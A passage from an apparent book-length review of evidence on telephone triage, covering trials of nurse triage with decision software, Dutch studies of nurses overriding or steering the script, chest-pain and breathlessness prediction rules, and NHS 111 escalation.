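Randomised trials avoid the differences in region and patients, but for a long time none separated the effect of the nurse from that of the script. In *The effects of telephone consultation and triage on healthcare use and patient satisfaction*, Bunn, Byrne and Kendall (2005) found only two randomised trials that compared nurses with doctors on the phone. In all the studies they reviewed where nurses gave the advice, the nurses used algorithms or protocols.

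The larger of the two studies took place in Wiltshire, in the south of England, where 55 GPs shared the out-of-hours care of 97,000 people. Lattimer, George and colleagues (1998), in *Safety and effectiveness of nurse telephone consultation in out of hours primary care*, paired similar evenings and weekends over a year and randomly chose which of each pair would have nurses on duty. When nurses were on duty, a receptionist passed calls to one of six experienced nurses, who had trained for six weeks and used decision-support software. Calls about babies under one and most second calls on the same day still went to a doctor. On the other evenings and weekends, the receptionist passed every call straight to a GP.

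The nurses received 7,184 calls and dealt with 49.8% of them without a GP. GPs gave 69% less telephone advice than on evenings without nurses, saw 38% fewer patients at the centre and made 23% fewer home visits. Lattimer and colleagues suggest that home visits fell because, without the nurses, a GP driving around rural Wiltshire would get a brief message from a receptionist with no training in assessment, and it could seem simpler to go to the address than to ring back.

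The researchers aimed to show that nurse evenings were no less safe than GP evenings, and set the limit at 125% of the events on GP evenings. For deaths within seven days of a call, the limit was 83, and the upper end of the confidence interval for nurse evenings was 75. Nurse evenings had fewer emergency admissions and slightly more visits to accident and emergency departments. The published paper counts these visits as equivalent too, but in her doctoral thesis on the same trial, *A randomised controlled trial of nurse telephone triage in out of hours*, Lattimer (1998) calls their equivalence "uncertain".

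This is good evidence that the service as a whole did not cause a large number of deaths, but deaths are a blunt measure of triage. Only 125 people died within a week of a call, at an average age of 83, and better triage would probably not have saved most of them. A nurse could undertriage many people with painful but survivable conditions without changing the number of deaths. Lattimer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether some patients got advice when they should have gone to hospital.

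The trial also cannot show what the software contributed. The nurse evenings introduced an experienced nurse, an immediate assessment and a script all at once, and GPs remained available as backup. The thesis records that the software was unavailable for 122 of the 1,352 hours when nurses were on duty, about 9%. At the average call rate, nurses would have taken about 650 calls during those hours. Comparing those calls with the rest would have come closer to isolating the script's effect than the trial did, but 650 calls are far too few to compare deaths.

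ESTEEM, a later and larger English trial, also tested triage by doctors. Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues (2014), in *Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice*, randomly assigned 42 general practices to triage by GPs, triage by nurses with software, or their usual way of booking appointments. The trial covered 20,990 patients who had rung during the day to ask for a same-day GP appointment. The main outcome was each patient's number of contacts with primary care or an emergency department over the next 28 days.

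| | GP triage | Nurse triage with software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient in 28 days | 2.65 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Average triage call | 4.0 min | 6.6 min | none |
| Deaths within 7 days | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Patients with an emergency admission within 7 days | 59 | 69 | 52 |
| Cost of care per patient over 28 days | £75.21 | £75.68 | £75.41 |

Both kinds of triage increased the number of contacts, because many patients spoke to someone on the phone and then came in anyway. After triage by a GP, 21% of patients needed nothing further for 28 days, compared with 8% after triage by a nurse. This fits the Danish finding that nurses using a script send more people on for care. Nurses' calls were about 1.6 times as long as GPs' in both countries. A nurse's triage call still cost less, at £7.62 including software and training, compared with £14.03 for a GP's. Nurse triage also reduced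 the number of patients GPs saw in person by 20%. The 50% reduction in GPs' workload found in Wiltshire did not occur in daytime practice, where callers had asked for an appointment.

ESTEEM provides little evidence about safety. Independent reviewers judged that none of the eight deaths was related to the trial. The odds of an emergency admission were 12% higher after nurse triage than after GP triage, but the confidence interval runs from 27% lower to 72% higher. Campbell and colleagues note that the trial was too small to compare safety. ESTEEM therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the lower undertriage found in Denmark.

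ESTEEM also changed several things at once. Its protocol, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage of patients requesting same day consultations* (Campbell, Britten and colleagues, 2013), describes nurse triage as a package of software, training and reorganised appointments, to be judged as a whole. *The effect of nurses' preparedness and nurse practitioner status on triage call management* reports that practices could pick any qualified nurse and that the nurses' experience varied. The GPs had no software, so any difference between the groups could again come from the profession or the script. The software supplied prompts for the assessment and suggested a plan, but the nurses did not have to follow its advice. ESTEEM's evidence on the safety of scripted nurses is therefore limited to nurses who could overrule the script.

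### The same nurses with and without the software

A study at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota came closer to separating the effect of the script from that of the person using it. In *Clinical decision support improves quality of telephone triage documentation*, North, Richards and colleagues (2014) compared 50 notes that 25 triage nurses wrote before the clinic introduced its software with 50 that the same nurses wrote using it two years later. Training might have explained any improvement, so they also included 50 notes by nurses who had completed the software course but had not used the software for those calls.

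Notes written with the software recorded an average of 37 symptoms that the patient did or did not have. The earlier notes and those by trained nurses working without the software each recorded between 10 and 11, so training alone had made no visible difference. The Mayo nurses could override the recommended urgency, so being required to accept it cannot explain the fuller notes.

The notes are an imperfect record of what nurses asked. The software writes every answer into the note automatically, but a nurse working without it might ask about a stiff neck, hear that there is none and not type it. Some of the difference between 10 and 37 must come from this. Still, the notes, the Dutch calls and the Copenhagen ratings together make it likely that much of a script's benefit comes from getting operators to ask questions they would otherwise skip, as the London figures on cardiac arrest had suggested.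 A trial could measure how much the questions protect patients by giving the same nurses the script for some calls and not for others, then following up the patients.

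## Dutch nurses who overrode the script for chest pain and stroke

Dutch triage nurses can raise or lower the urgency level, whereas the London dispatchers could only raise a code, and did so too rarely for anyone to judge their hunches. The nurses also have clinical training and a GP supervising them. Researchers can find out what was wrong with each caller because hospitals send discharge letters to the patient's own GP. A group at the University Medical Centre in Utrecht used those letters in two studies, one on chest discomfort and one on suspected stroke, of calls to nine out-of-hours services between 2014 and 2016.

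In both studies, researchers listened to the recorded calls without knowing the diagnosis. They noted the urgency level the script had recommended and the level the nurse finally chose, then compared both with the diagnosis in the GP's records.

### What the chest pain overrides gained and cost

The chest study covered 2,023 callers with pain, pressure or tightness. Of these, 227 had an acute coronary syndrome (ACS), meaning a heart attack or unstable angina. Another 58 had a different life-threatening condition, such as a blood clot in the lung, bringing the total to 285 serious cases, or 14% of callers. The researchers counted U1 and U2, the levels at which help is due within an hour, as high urgency.

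Nurses overruled the script in 13.2% of calls, mostly upwards. Wouters (2023), a GP and the study's lead author, gives the accuracy before and after. The script alone had a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.43, while the final decisions had a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.34. For 2,023 callers, that works out at roughly these numbers:

| | Serious condition (285 callers) | No serious condition (1,738 callers) |
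|---|---|---|
| High urgency from the script | 208 | 991 |
| High urgency after overrides | 245 | 1,147 |
| Difference | 37 more | 156 more |

The counts are approximate because the published proportions are rounded. The study's breakdown by diagnosis gives 35 extra serious cases instead of 37, which does not change the argument.

The overrides therefore produced about four false alarms for each extra serious case caught (156 divided by 37 is 4.2). If all errors counted equally, as they did in Grove and Meehl's comparisons, the nurses would have made things worse, because the script correctly classified 47% of callers as high or low urgency and the final decisions only 41%. The overrides are worthwhile if missing a serious case is more than 4.2 times as bad as a needless urgent response, and few doctors would dispute that it is. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score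 and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, cite earlier research that put the acceptable maximum at 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per ACS case.

### Why this was more than extra caution

As in the earlier chest pain example, the nurses' overrides should be compared with random upgrades. The script gave 824 callers a low urgency, and 77 of them (about one in eleven) were seriously ill. Upgrading 193 of the 824 at random would have caught about 18 serious cases and raised sensitivity to 0.79. The nurses' overrides also produced a net 193 upgrades, but caught 37 serious cases, or about one for every five net upgrades.

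Calls upgraded to a given urgency level should resemble those the script itself puts there. The London study was too small to test this, but the Dutch upgrades met the standard. About 17% of the callers whom the script rated high-urgency were seriously ill, compared with 19% of the net upgrades, so the nurses' extra urgent responses were at least as justified as the script's own.

The figure of 193 is the net result of upgrades and downgrades. Nurses raised the level in 11.0% of calls, about 223, and lowered it in about 45. If none of the 45 had a serious condition, 37 of the 223 upgraded calls did, or one in six. If some of the 45 did, the upgrades must have caught more than 37. Had nurses chosen the 223 calls at random, they would have caught about 21 serious cases, and almost never 37.

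Another possible explanation is that the nurses simply raised U3 callers. The low-urgency group runs from U3 down to telephone advice, so the script had already placed these callers above the rest. If they made up less than half of the group and included nearly all of its serious cases, a nurse who picked among them at random could still have been right one time in five.

But nurses knew things that the script left out. The script's chest pain questions listed by Manten and colleagues cover the type, duration, severity, course, location and radiation of the pain, and accompanying symptoms such as sweating. None concerns the caller's age or sex. Wouters and colleagues later looked for predictors of ACS and found that age and sex alone predicted it better than the script did.

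The c-statistic measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen ill caller gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen well one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect rule scores 1. The script scored 0.59, while age and sex together scored 0.72. Every nurse knew the caller's age and sex during the call and could also hear how the caller sounded. Some of this probably influenced which calls the nurses raised.

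### Suspected stroke

The second study, *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, covered 1,269 callers with symptoms such as a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech. Serious illness was much more common than in the first study. Half of the callers had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a temporary loss of blood supply to part of the brain that often precedes a stroke. Another 5% had a different life-threatening condition.

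Nurses changed the script's recommendation for 541 callers (42.6%), raising the urgency for 364 and lowering it for 177. That is over three times the override rate reported for chest pain, but the two studies seem to have counted overrides differently. In the chest pain study, upgrades minus downgrades equaled 8.8% of calls, exactly the rise in the share of high-urgency callers. This suggests that its rate includes only overrides that crossed the line between U3 and U2, whereas the stroke rate includes every change of level. The difference between the rates therefore doesn't show that nurses trusted the stroke questions less.

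With the nurses' overrides, sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.86 and specificity fell from 0.48 to 0.40. About 97 more serious cases were rated urgently enough, and there were about 46 more false alarms. About two-thirds of the net upgrades were serious, compared with about two-fifths of the callers the script had rated low.

These figures make the overrides look better than they were because of how the study scored U3. The researchers accepted U3 as urgent enough for a patient with a TIA or minor stroke, since treatment to prevent a second stroke can wait a few hours. The published counts show that they also accepted U3 as low enough for a patient with nothing serious. A nurse who moved callers from U4 to U3 could therefore be scored as correct for those with a TIA without being scored as wrong for those with migraine. If only U1 and U2 had counted as urgent, the script's sensitivity would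 have been 0.68.

Overruling the script was worthwhile because it improved safety, but 46 more people without a serious condition got an urgent response. The study's conclusion that safety improved "without compromising efficiency" is too generous. It relies on the overlap between the confidence intervals for the two specificities, which is a poor test of whether they differ because both figures come from the same callers.

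Nurses may sometimes have been correcting their own choice of main complaint, since a stroke can begin with dizziness or trouble seeing. The script gave a low urgency to 87 of the 108 callers whom nurses entered under "dizziness" and to 25 of the 27 entered under "vision problem". When a nurse raised the urgency of one of these calls, the original error could lie in the script's questions for that complaint or in the decision to use them for a possible stroke.

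### How much of the credit belongs to the nurses

The stroke study attributes the improvement to "triage nurses and/or their GP supervisors" and cannot separate the two. Nurses consulted a GP in 59% of the stroke calls. Wouters credits the gain in the chest pain study to consultation between nurse and GP, although the original paper credited the nurses who overruled the script. Many of the changes were probably closer to escalations than to overrides by a nurse alone. The results support a service in which trained nurses can question the script and ask a doctor within minutes. They are weaker evidence for letting nurses overrule it unaided, and provide little evidence about operators without clinical training.

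The researchers also had to reconstruct many of the final decisions. A record might show U3 although the nurse could be heard telling the caller that an ambulance was on its way. Where the final level was unclear, three experienced GPs who did not know the diagnosis decided what it had been. They did this for about 300 chest calls (about 15%), which is more than the 267 or so overrides in that study, and for about 250 stroke calls (about 20%), which is nearly half the number of overrides in that one.

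Much of the evidence about overrides therefore depends on the panel. Its members could not be swayed by the diagnosis, but an alarming conversation may have led them to assume an urgent response, which would make the final decisions look better than they were. Interviews with the same nurses help explain why the records were so incomplete.

Missing diagnoses seem to be a smaller problem. The researchers could not obtain a diagnosis for about a third of the chest callers and a quarter of the stroke callers, but these patients resembled the others in the characteristics the researchers compared. The studies also had less of a conflict of interest than the London one. The foundation that maintains the NTS helped pay for the chest study, but the study found the foundation's script neither safe nor efficient.

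Even after the overrides, 14% of the serious cases in each study had too low an urgency. Of the 41 such people in the chest pain study, 36 had a U3 (a GP should see them within three hours), three had a U4 and two received only telephone advice. About 6% of the callers with a low chest pain urgency after the overrides were seriously ill, down from 9% before. Manten and colleagues give 1% as an acceptable rate of missed diagnoses. Comparing the 6% with that rate is a little harsh because a U3 is a delay and not a missed diagnosis, although three hours is a long delay during a heart attack.

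### Shortness of breath, where overrides went the other way

The Utrecht group later studied people who called two out-of-hours services with shortness of breath between September 2020 and August 2021. Overrides did not make triage safer for these callers. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events*, report that sensitivity went from 0.56 to 0.54 with the overrides, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity rose from 0.61 to 0.65, a statistically significant change.

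On balance, nurses and GPs lowered the script's urgency recommendations. Among the 1,935 callers with a recorded urgency, they rated about 55 fewer non-serious cases and about six fewer serious cases as urgent than the script did. Roughly one in ten of the net downgrades therefore involved a seriously ill caller, compared with more than one in five of the callers the script had rated high-urgency. The staff still seem to have distinguished sicker callers from healthier ones, but they used that ability to reduce urgent visits, which was an odd priority when the script had already missed 44% of the serious cases.

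The pandemic may partly explain the difference. Severe Covid-19 accounted for 116 of the 329 life-threatening events, and neither the script nor the staff's judgment had been tested on it for long. The result is still a reason not to assume that overrides always protect patients. How many callers a nurse sends for urgent care depends on how much risk the service accepts, as well as on the nurse's ability to tell who is sicker.

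### A rule based on diagnoses

If nurses add facts that apply to every caller, such as age, a service can put those facts in the script instead of relying on each nurse to remember them. They are common enough to script, unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Wouters, Zwart and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a prediction rule*, set out to do this for chest pain, again with some of the money coming from the NTS foundation. They used 2,192 calls to seven out-of-hours services and tested which facts predicted ACS. Seven did:

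- age
- sex
- symptoms that had lasted less than 12 hours
- a pressing or heavy feeling on the chest
- pain that spreads
- sweating
- a call between midnight and 9 a.m.

The rule had a c-statistic of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for the script's recommendations. The researchers built the rule from calls to six services and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until they had tested it on each service. This comparison does not show how the rule would have done against the nurses' final decisions.

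*Acute pijn op de borst* (Willemsen, 2023) describes a caller with all these risk factors. A 67-year-old man calls at four in the morning because a heavy pain in the middle of his chest has just woken him. The pain spreads to both arms, and he is sweating.

The severity of chest pain has almost no value in predicting ACS, although the script includes a pain score. The chance of ACS was about twice as high at night as during the day. Only one of the roughly 400 callers under 40 had ACS, so Wouters argues that an ambulance is in principle unnecessary at that age, though nurses should stay alert. Among men, the risk climbs from almost zero at 40 to about 20% at 55 and then stays level. It rises more slowly among women, reaching 18% at 90.

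The 61-year-old man whose chest had felt tight since lunch therefore starts with a risk of about 20%, before anyone asks about his pain. That is far above the 5% threshold derived earlier from Recht's formula, so on that weighting he should have been rated high urgency whatever happened on the stairs.

Spek and colleagues built a similar rule for shortness of breath. The existing script checks whether the patient is coughing blood, drooling, seriously ill or feverish. Of these, the new rule keeps only fever, and it adds age, sex, coughing, wheezing, being unable to speak in full sentences, calling at night, and whether somebody else made the call. Somebody else had called for 74% of patients with a life-threatening condition, compared with 46% of the others.

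| Shortness of breath | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| After overrides | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| New rule, high urgency at a risk of 17% or more | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| New rule, high urgency at a risk of 10% or more | 0.89 | 0.48 |

At the 17% threshold, the new rule did better than the script and the staff on both measures. Meehl would have predicted this result for a formula fitted to real outcomes. The comparison somewhat favours the rule because Spek and colleagues tested it on the same callers they had used to build it, although they applied a statistical correction. They also had to estimate many answers that were missing from the recordings. They want the rule tested on callers from after the pandemic before services adopt it.

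### From the rule to the revised script

The Dutch chest pain script changed in October 2024 to include elements of the Utrecht rule. The original rule combines the evidence about a caller into a probability, but the script's designers converted it into a decision tree, which sorts callers through a series of branches. Research supporting the original rule does not necessarily apply to the tree, and Manten and colleagues report that nobody had externally validated the tree.

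They tried it on 280 people who had called a service in Alkmaar, north of Amsterdam, before the revision. Within six weeks, 36 of them had died or needed urgent hospital treatment for the cause of their chest pain, including 13 with ACS.

| Alkmaar callers | Old script | Revised script |
|---|---|---|
| Given a high urgency | 231 of 280 | 94 of 280 |
| Deaths and urgent conditions rated high | 35 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
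| ACS cases rated high | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

The test probably makes the revised script look much more dangerous than it is. The nurses in Alkmaar had been working through the old questions, so their records lacked several facts that the revised script needs, and Manten and colleagues treated anything unrecorded as absent. The records didn't give the type of pain for half of the 280 callers, whether it spread for 46%, or accompanying symptoms such as sweating for 57%. All three bear on predictors in the Utrecht rule, so scoring so many blanks as "no" was bound to push callers towards low urgency.

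The old script's near-perfect score is also misleading, because nurses completed the study's extra questions for only 22% of eligible callers, and these tended to be the ones who already sounded ill. Every estimate is imprecise because there were only 36 events in total. Manten and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and ask for a proper evaluation soon.

Dutch nurses cannot rely on the override figures from 2014 to 2016 as a guide to the current script. If the revised version does give fewer callers a high urgency, more seriously ill callers will depend on a nurse to raise their urgency, and lowering it further will be riskier than before.

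The Alkmaar study was mainly designed to test two short checklists that doctors use for chest pain in daytime practice. One of them, the INTERCHEST score, normally includes a point if the doctor suspects something serious. Manten and colleagues replaced this with the nurse's sense of alarm on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave a point for 5.5 or more. This makes the nurse's hunch part of the score, so she doesn't have to override the rule to use it.

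Including a clinician's hunch in the score didn't help much. For deaths and urgent conditions, the INTERCHEST score had a c-statistic of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the old script and 0.67 for the Marburg Heart Score, which has no item for a hunch. Differences this small mean little in 280 callers. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, an earlier study, applied both checklists to past calls and found them better than the script. INTERCHEST may also discard most of what a nurse has noticed, because it adds one point if she feels alarmed but doesn't record why or how strongly.

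### What the script leaves to the nurse on purpose

Some omissions from the Dutch script are deliberate. Stichting NTS's January 2026 explanation of its latest changes, *Verantwoording doorgevoerde aanpassingen in versie 11.20*, states that the criteria do not spell out contextual factors and alarm signals because nurses must always take them into account.

Under this policy, the script's owner intends nurses to add what they know to the recommendation before they act on it, so the fairest measure of the Dutch system is the accuracy of the final decision. The drawback is that the screen doesn't show which facts are missing. An experienced nurse may know that the chest pain questions left out age, but a new colleague could reasonably assume that a national standard had included it.

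Stichting NTS does add facts to the script when it considers them important enough. In December 2024, it added a rule that chest pain after cocaine use gets a U1. Cocaine can cause a heart attack in people whose age would otherwise put them at low risk, so the rule is close to a broken-leg exception written into the script. The foundation has also changed the urgency levels for eye complaints to match the Dutch stroke guideline as revised in December 2024. In the stroke study, the script had given a low urgency to nearly all the callers whom nurses entered under "vision problem".

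Even a better script can use only what a caller is able to describe. *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome* is the protocol for a Dutch trial of a rapid blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The trial has been enrolling patients at out-of-hours services since March 2023. Ambulance crews are to use a similar test with a risk score under a national plan adopted in June 2025, according to Ambulancezorg Nederland's *Acuut Coronair Syndroom*. If crews can safely rule out a heart attack without taking the patient to hospital, false alarms will be less of a burden, and nurses could reasonably raise the urgency of more chest pain calls than they did in 2014 to 2016.

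## How nurses steer the script without recording an override

The Dutch override rates count only calls in which the final urgency level differed from the one on the screen. A nurse who disagrees with the script can also change an answer until the screen shows the level she wants. One Dutch nurse was talking to a woman with a pressing chest pain that had started less than 12 hours earlier. The nurse wanted a U1, which means an ambulance, but the answers so far did not produce one. She looked for symptoms that would raise the urgency and finally set the pain score to severe. The software then recommended a U1, so she no longer had to explain her decision to the GP, and the record would show no disagreement with the script.

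Her account comes from *Tinkering and overruling the computer decision support system* (Wouters, Zwart and colleagues, 2020), an interview study with 24 triage nurses at nine out-of-hours centres. The researchers played the nurses recordings of their own calls about possible heart problems and asked what they had been thinking. When the script did not fit their assessment, the nurses overruled it, followed it, left the decision to the GP, or "tinkered" by adjusting their entries until the recommendation matched. The study uses "nurses" for all 24, but 20 of them had trained as doctors' assistants.

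### From the first impression to the last answer

Steering starts with the nurse's impression of the caller. The Dutch nurses listened for fast breathing, gasping and hurried speech, and pictured how the patient was sitting and the colour of their skin. When Derkx and colleagues tested call takers using actors, the call takers likewise seemed to them to make a "rapid clinical scan" before reaching a conclusion. The impression gives the nurse an urgency level to aim for, though it doesn't yet change anything in the software.

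Next the nurse chooses the main complaint. *Nurses' views of using computerized decision support software in NHS Direct* (O'Cathain, Sampson and colleagues, 2004) reports interviews held in 2000 with 24 nurses on NHS Direct, the national advice line that came before NHS 111. As the nurses got to know the common sets of questions, they learned which set to open, and which route to take through it, to get the result they had in mind. One spoke of "making the guideline work for you". Another said she knew the chest pain questions would give "a high end point straight away".

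The complaint a nurse selects can strongly affect the urgency the script assigns. In the Dutch stroke study, the script gave most of the callers entered under "dizziness" a low urgency. The Mayo Clinic limits the nurse's choice. North and colleagues explain that its software has 140 sets of questions, and that a nurse whose caller has several symptoms must open the set for the most urgent one. The nurse still has to judge which symptom that is.

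A nurse can also settle on a complaint too early. In *The impact of using computer decision-support software in primary care*, Murdoch, Barnes and colleagues recorded calls at an English general practice taking part in the ESTEEM trial, and for ten of them they also recorded the nurse's screen. A woman said she had felt dizzy and sick for two weeks. The nurse was already typing "nausea" when the woman described back pain so bad that she had been unable to get out of bed. She suspected a water infection, but the software now had questions about nausea, and the nurse began with those.

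Nurses also reword the questions. *Question design in nurse-led and GP-led telephone triage* (2014) compared the nurses' calls with calls at a second practice, where GPs triaged patients without software. The nurses often turned a question into a statement for the caller to confirm, usually one that favoured the answer "no problem". The woman with back pain, for example, heard "And you're passing urine okay", so she would have had to contradict the nurse to report a slight difficulty. GPs more often asked for information outright. The nurses may have been trying to get through a long list, since they asked about 15 questions per call and the GPs between five and six.

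Sometimes the nurse answers for the caller. In one call, the back pain questions included one about dizziness on standing up, and the nurse clicked "yes" without asking it because the caller had already complained of dizziness. The software displayed an instruction to call an emergency ambulance immediately, but the nurse closed it and carried on. When the software recommended an ambulance again at the end, she closed the program and booked the caller a GP appointment for the same day. Earlier in the call, the nurse had entered the same dizziness as "possible/mild". The caller had first said she was "really dizzy", but then said she did not feel she would fall over. Both entries were defensible, but only the "yes" triggered the ambulance instruction. The software also treats certain unanswered questions as if the caller had given the most dangerous answer, which gives nurses a reason to enter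 something even when they have not asked.

Finally, nurses can choose how strong an answer to enter, as the Dutch nurse did when she set the pain score to severe. Many inexact entries are not meant to steer the script, but nobody reading the record later could tell them from those that are. Another Dutch nurse had callers whose pain was both pressing and stabbing, and because the script allowed only one type, she entered "unclear". In the English practice, a patient said she was sick every time she ate. The software required the number of times in six hours, so the nurse moved the mouse up and down the options and settled on "unsure".

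Some nurses use the software only after they have made up their minds. Holmström, Gustafsson and colleagues observed nurses in Swedish primary care for *Telephone nurses' use of a decision support system* (2019). *Malpractice claimed calls within the Swedish Healthcare Direct* (Björkman, Engström and colleagues, 2021) cites these observations as evidence that experienced nurses used the software after the call, only to confirm their assessment. A nurse who works this way already knows what result she wants when she starts entering answers.

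### Why steering is easier than overriding

Nurses have reasons to avoid an open override. Dutch nurses usually have to discuss it with the GP. Their managers also listen to recorded calls and score them, and one nurse said she had been told to keep more closely to the script. Some NHS Direct sites did not allow nurses to lower the recommended urgency at all. At those sites, steering the script was the only way to give a caller a lower level without breaking the rule. O'Cathain and colleagues concluded that steering let nurses manage the risk to the patient while protecting themselves, because their advice matched the software's. A ban on overrides is therefore certain to reduce the number recorded, but nurses may disagree with the software just as often.

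In the Dutch interviews, beginners tended to follow the script or ask the GP, while experienced nurses were more inclined to tinker with the script or overrule it. Two nurses with the same adherence score may have worked quite differently.

Nurses also come to rely on the software. O'Cathain and colleagues describe nurses who came to regard its questions as their own knowledge, and only one of the 24 felt confident about assessing callers without it. University of Gävle's *Telenursing in Sweden* reports that Swedish nurses found their software incomplete and poorly adapted to the way they worked, but that it still gave them a sense of security. The nurses whom Murdoch and colleagues recorded rarely departed from the software's questions to follow up what the patient wanted to discuss, though they had been using it for only about eight weeks. When the recorded decision matches the software's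 recommendation, the nurse may have steered the software towards it, deferred to it, or simply thought it was right.

### The case for letting nurses steer

A script has no field for a frightened voice or for a patient who gasps between words. If it also makes overriding difficult, a nurse can act on what she hears only by changing an answer. The nurse who exaggerated the pain score probably had good grounds for wanting an ambulance, since pressing pain and a recent onset are both in the Utrecht rule for predicting acute coronary syndrome. Her result was defensible, but she reached it by recording a false answer about pain severity, which has almost no predictive value.

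Open overrides made triage safer for Dutch callers with chest pain, and nurses' knowledge could well help too when they apply it through the answers they enter. O'Cathain and colleagues thought the gradual merging of nurse and software was "probably desirable", but added that nobody had yet shown that it led to better decisions. When McGrath and Swift commented on the Dutch interviews in *Telehealth assessment by nurses is a high-level skill*, they still knew of little or no research on whether mental pictures and tinkering make triage more accurate. Much of the research on these calls is purely qualitative, including 40 of the 62 studies that Fotland, Midtbø and colleagues (2024) reviewed in *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*. The Dutch interviews cannot show how common tinkering is, because the researchers asked for calls in which the nurse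 had doubted the urgency.

Unlike steering the script, an open override usually brings in a GP. The nurse who changed the pain score did so partly to avoid talking to one. An open override could have got her caller the same ambulance and a doctor's opinion as well.

### What the record no longer shows

Steering makes an adherence score unreliable, because a manager who compares the recommended urgency with the final one will count a steered call as fully adherent. The Dutch studies of open overrides have a related problem. Their measure of the script's accuracy included any answers that nurses had adjusted, so nurses may have caught some of the heart attacks credited to the script.

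Investigations of serious errors can go wrong in the same way. Björkman and colleagues examined all 35 malpractice claims about calls to Sweden's national nurse line from 2011 to 2018. In 18 of them, the investigators named a failure to use or follow the software as a cause, compared with 7 of 33 in the previous eight years. These counts alone don't show that adherence is safer, because the study has no figure for how often nurses departed from the software in the millions of calls that ended well. The increase also followed a law that moved the investigations from a national authority to the healthcare providers, who require their nurses to use the software. A nurse who had steered the software to a low urgency would seem to have followed it, so her mistake might not be among the 18.

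The damage is greater if developers use the records to revise the script. Suppose 1,000 people call with chest pain, 100 of them are having a heart attack, and the risk is the same however severe the pain is. Nurses hear something worrying from 100 callers with moderate pain and enter "severe" to get them an ambulance. Twenty of these callers are having a heart attack, about the same proportion as in the Dutch overrides for chest pain.

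| | Callers | Heart attacks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers who said "severe" | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Callers who said "moderate" | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Nurse entered "severe" | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| Nurse entered "moderate" | 700 | 60 | 9% |

In the records, severe pain seems to raise the risk by more than half. A developer who trusted the records would give severity more weight, and the new script would upgrade callers with severe pain who are in no more danger than anyone else. It would still omit whatever the nurses heard. Researchers can avoid the false answers by listening to call recordings, as the Utrecht group did, but this takes far longer than exporting a database.

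Bias can get into the records too. For *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance* (2016), Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues gave French emergency dispatchers a simulated call from the father of a two-year-old. The child had just had a convulsion brought on by fever but now seemed well, and three physicians who reviewed the case agreed it did not need an emergency ambulance. All the dispatchers heard the same actor, but the researchers had altered his voice to sound deeper and more physically dominant for some and less so for others. The 34 physicians who took part sent an emergency ambulance to 88% of the deep-voiced callers and 41% of the others. Among 50 dispatchers without medical training, the figures were 29% and 25%.

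Unlike a patient's own breathing, the pitch of the father's voice revealed nothing about the child's condition. The physicians in this experiment chose the ambulance openly, so it does not show that nurses pass such a bias on to a script. If a nurse did, she would enter it as a symptom, and an auditor would see a record of a very ill child with no sign that an imposing father had influenced it.

### Lay advisers who keep to the screen

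NHS 111 trains its lay advisers to follow the software's prompts closely. Morgan and Muskett (2020), in *Interactional misalignment in the UK NHS 111 healthcare telephone triage service*, analysed one regional provider's recordings of 40 routine calls and of calls that had led to serious incidents between 2014 and 2016. Despite their training, advisers still had to make an important choice early in the call. They asked for "a brief reason for the call", to which people might say almost anything, and then had to turn the reply into a complaint that the software could assess.

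One caller with chronic lung disease rang because a nebuliser, a machine for inhaling medicine, had broken. The caller mentioned bad breathing to explain why the machine mattered. The adviser then assessed breathlessness, and the call ended with an ambulance. The ambulance may have been the right result, since the caller had been more breathless than usual for two days, but the caller and adviser never agreed on what the problem was.

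In another call, the caller was asked about stomach pain and mentioned that it sometimes moved up into the chest. The adviser followed up on the chest pain, and when the caller said it was "a little minor at the moment", replied, "But you've got some, yeah?" The software required a yes or a no. An ambulance was sent, although the caller had also said that the pain was in the stomach at that moment. So even lay advisers reword questions and choose between answers. They do it to give the software an answer it can use, whereas an experienced nurse may do it to get the urgency she thinks the patient needs.

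Nurses also have more freedom to reject a result that looks wrong, as the English nurse did when the software recommended an ambulance for a dizzy woman. Morgan and Muskett argue that lay advisers cannot do this, which makes a poor choice of complaint more dangerous. Lay advisers may have one advantage, since the caller's voice hardly affected the dispatchers without medical training in the French experiment.

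In one of the serious incidents, somebody rang about a girl who had come home from school, kept being sick, was unsteady and had blurred vision. She had an existing condition that made these symptoms an emergency, but the caller did not mention it at the start, and none of the later questions covered it. NHS Digital, which developed the script, planned to use the study's findings to keep information from the start of a call available throughout the assessment. That might help somebody with a broken nebuliser, but it would not have helped the girl, because the adviser never learned of her condition.

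## England's transfer of difficult calls from script readers to clinicians

Lay advisers at NHS 111, England's urgent care line, cannot reject a script's result that looks wrong, but they can transfer the caller to a clinician who can. The service depends on these transfers. Nurses assessed callers on its predecessor, NHS Direct. On NHS 111, which *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* dates to 2010, a lay adviser speaks to callers first, and clinicians speak only to those who seem to need one.

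NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Clinicians assessed 7.8 million callers, or 45% of those who went through triage.

A caller can reach a clinician either because the script recommends speaking to one within a set time or because the adviser abandons the script partway through, which NHS Pathways calls an "early exit". The clinician may work in the same call centre or for a local service that rings the patient back.

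### When an adviser should escalate

NHS England set out the grounds for escalation in July 2026, in a letter to the coroner who had investigated the death of a caller, Oliver Shelley. According to NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), an adviser should bring in a clinician when a call involves any of these:

- three "not sure" answers
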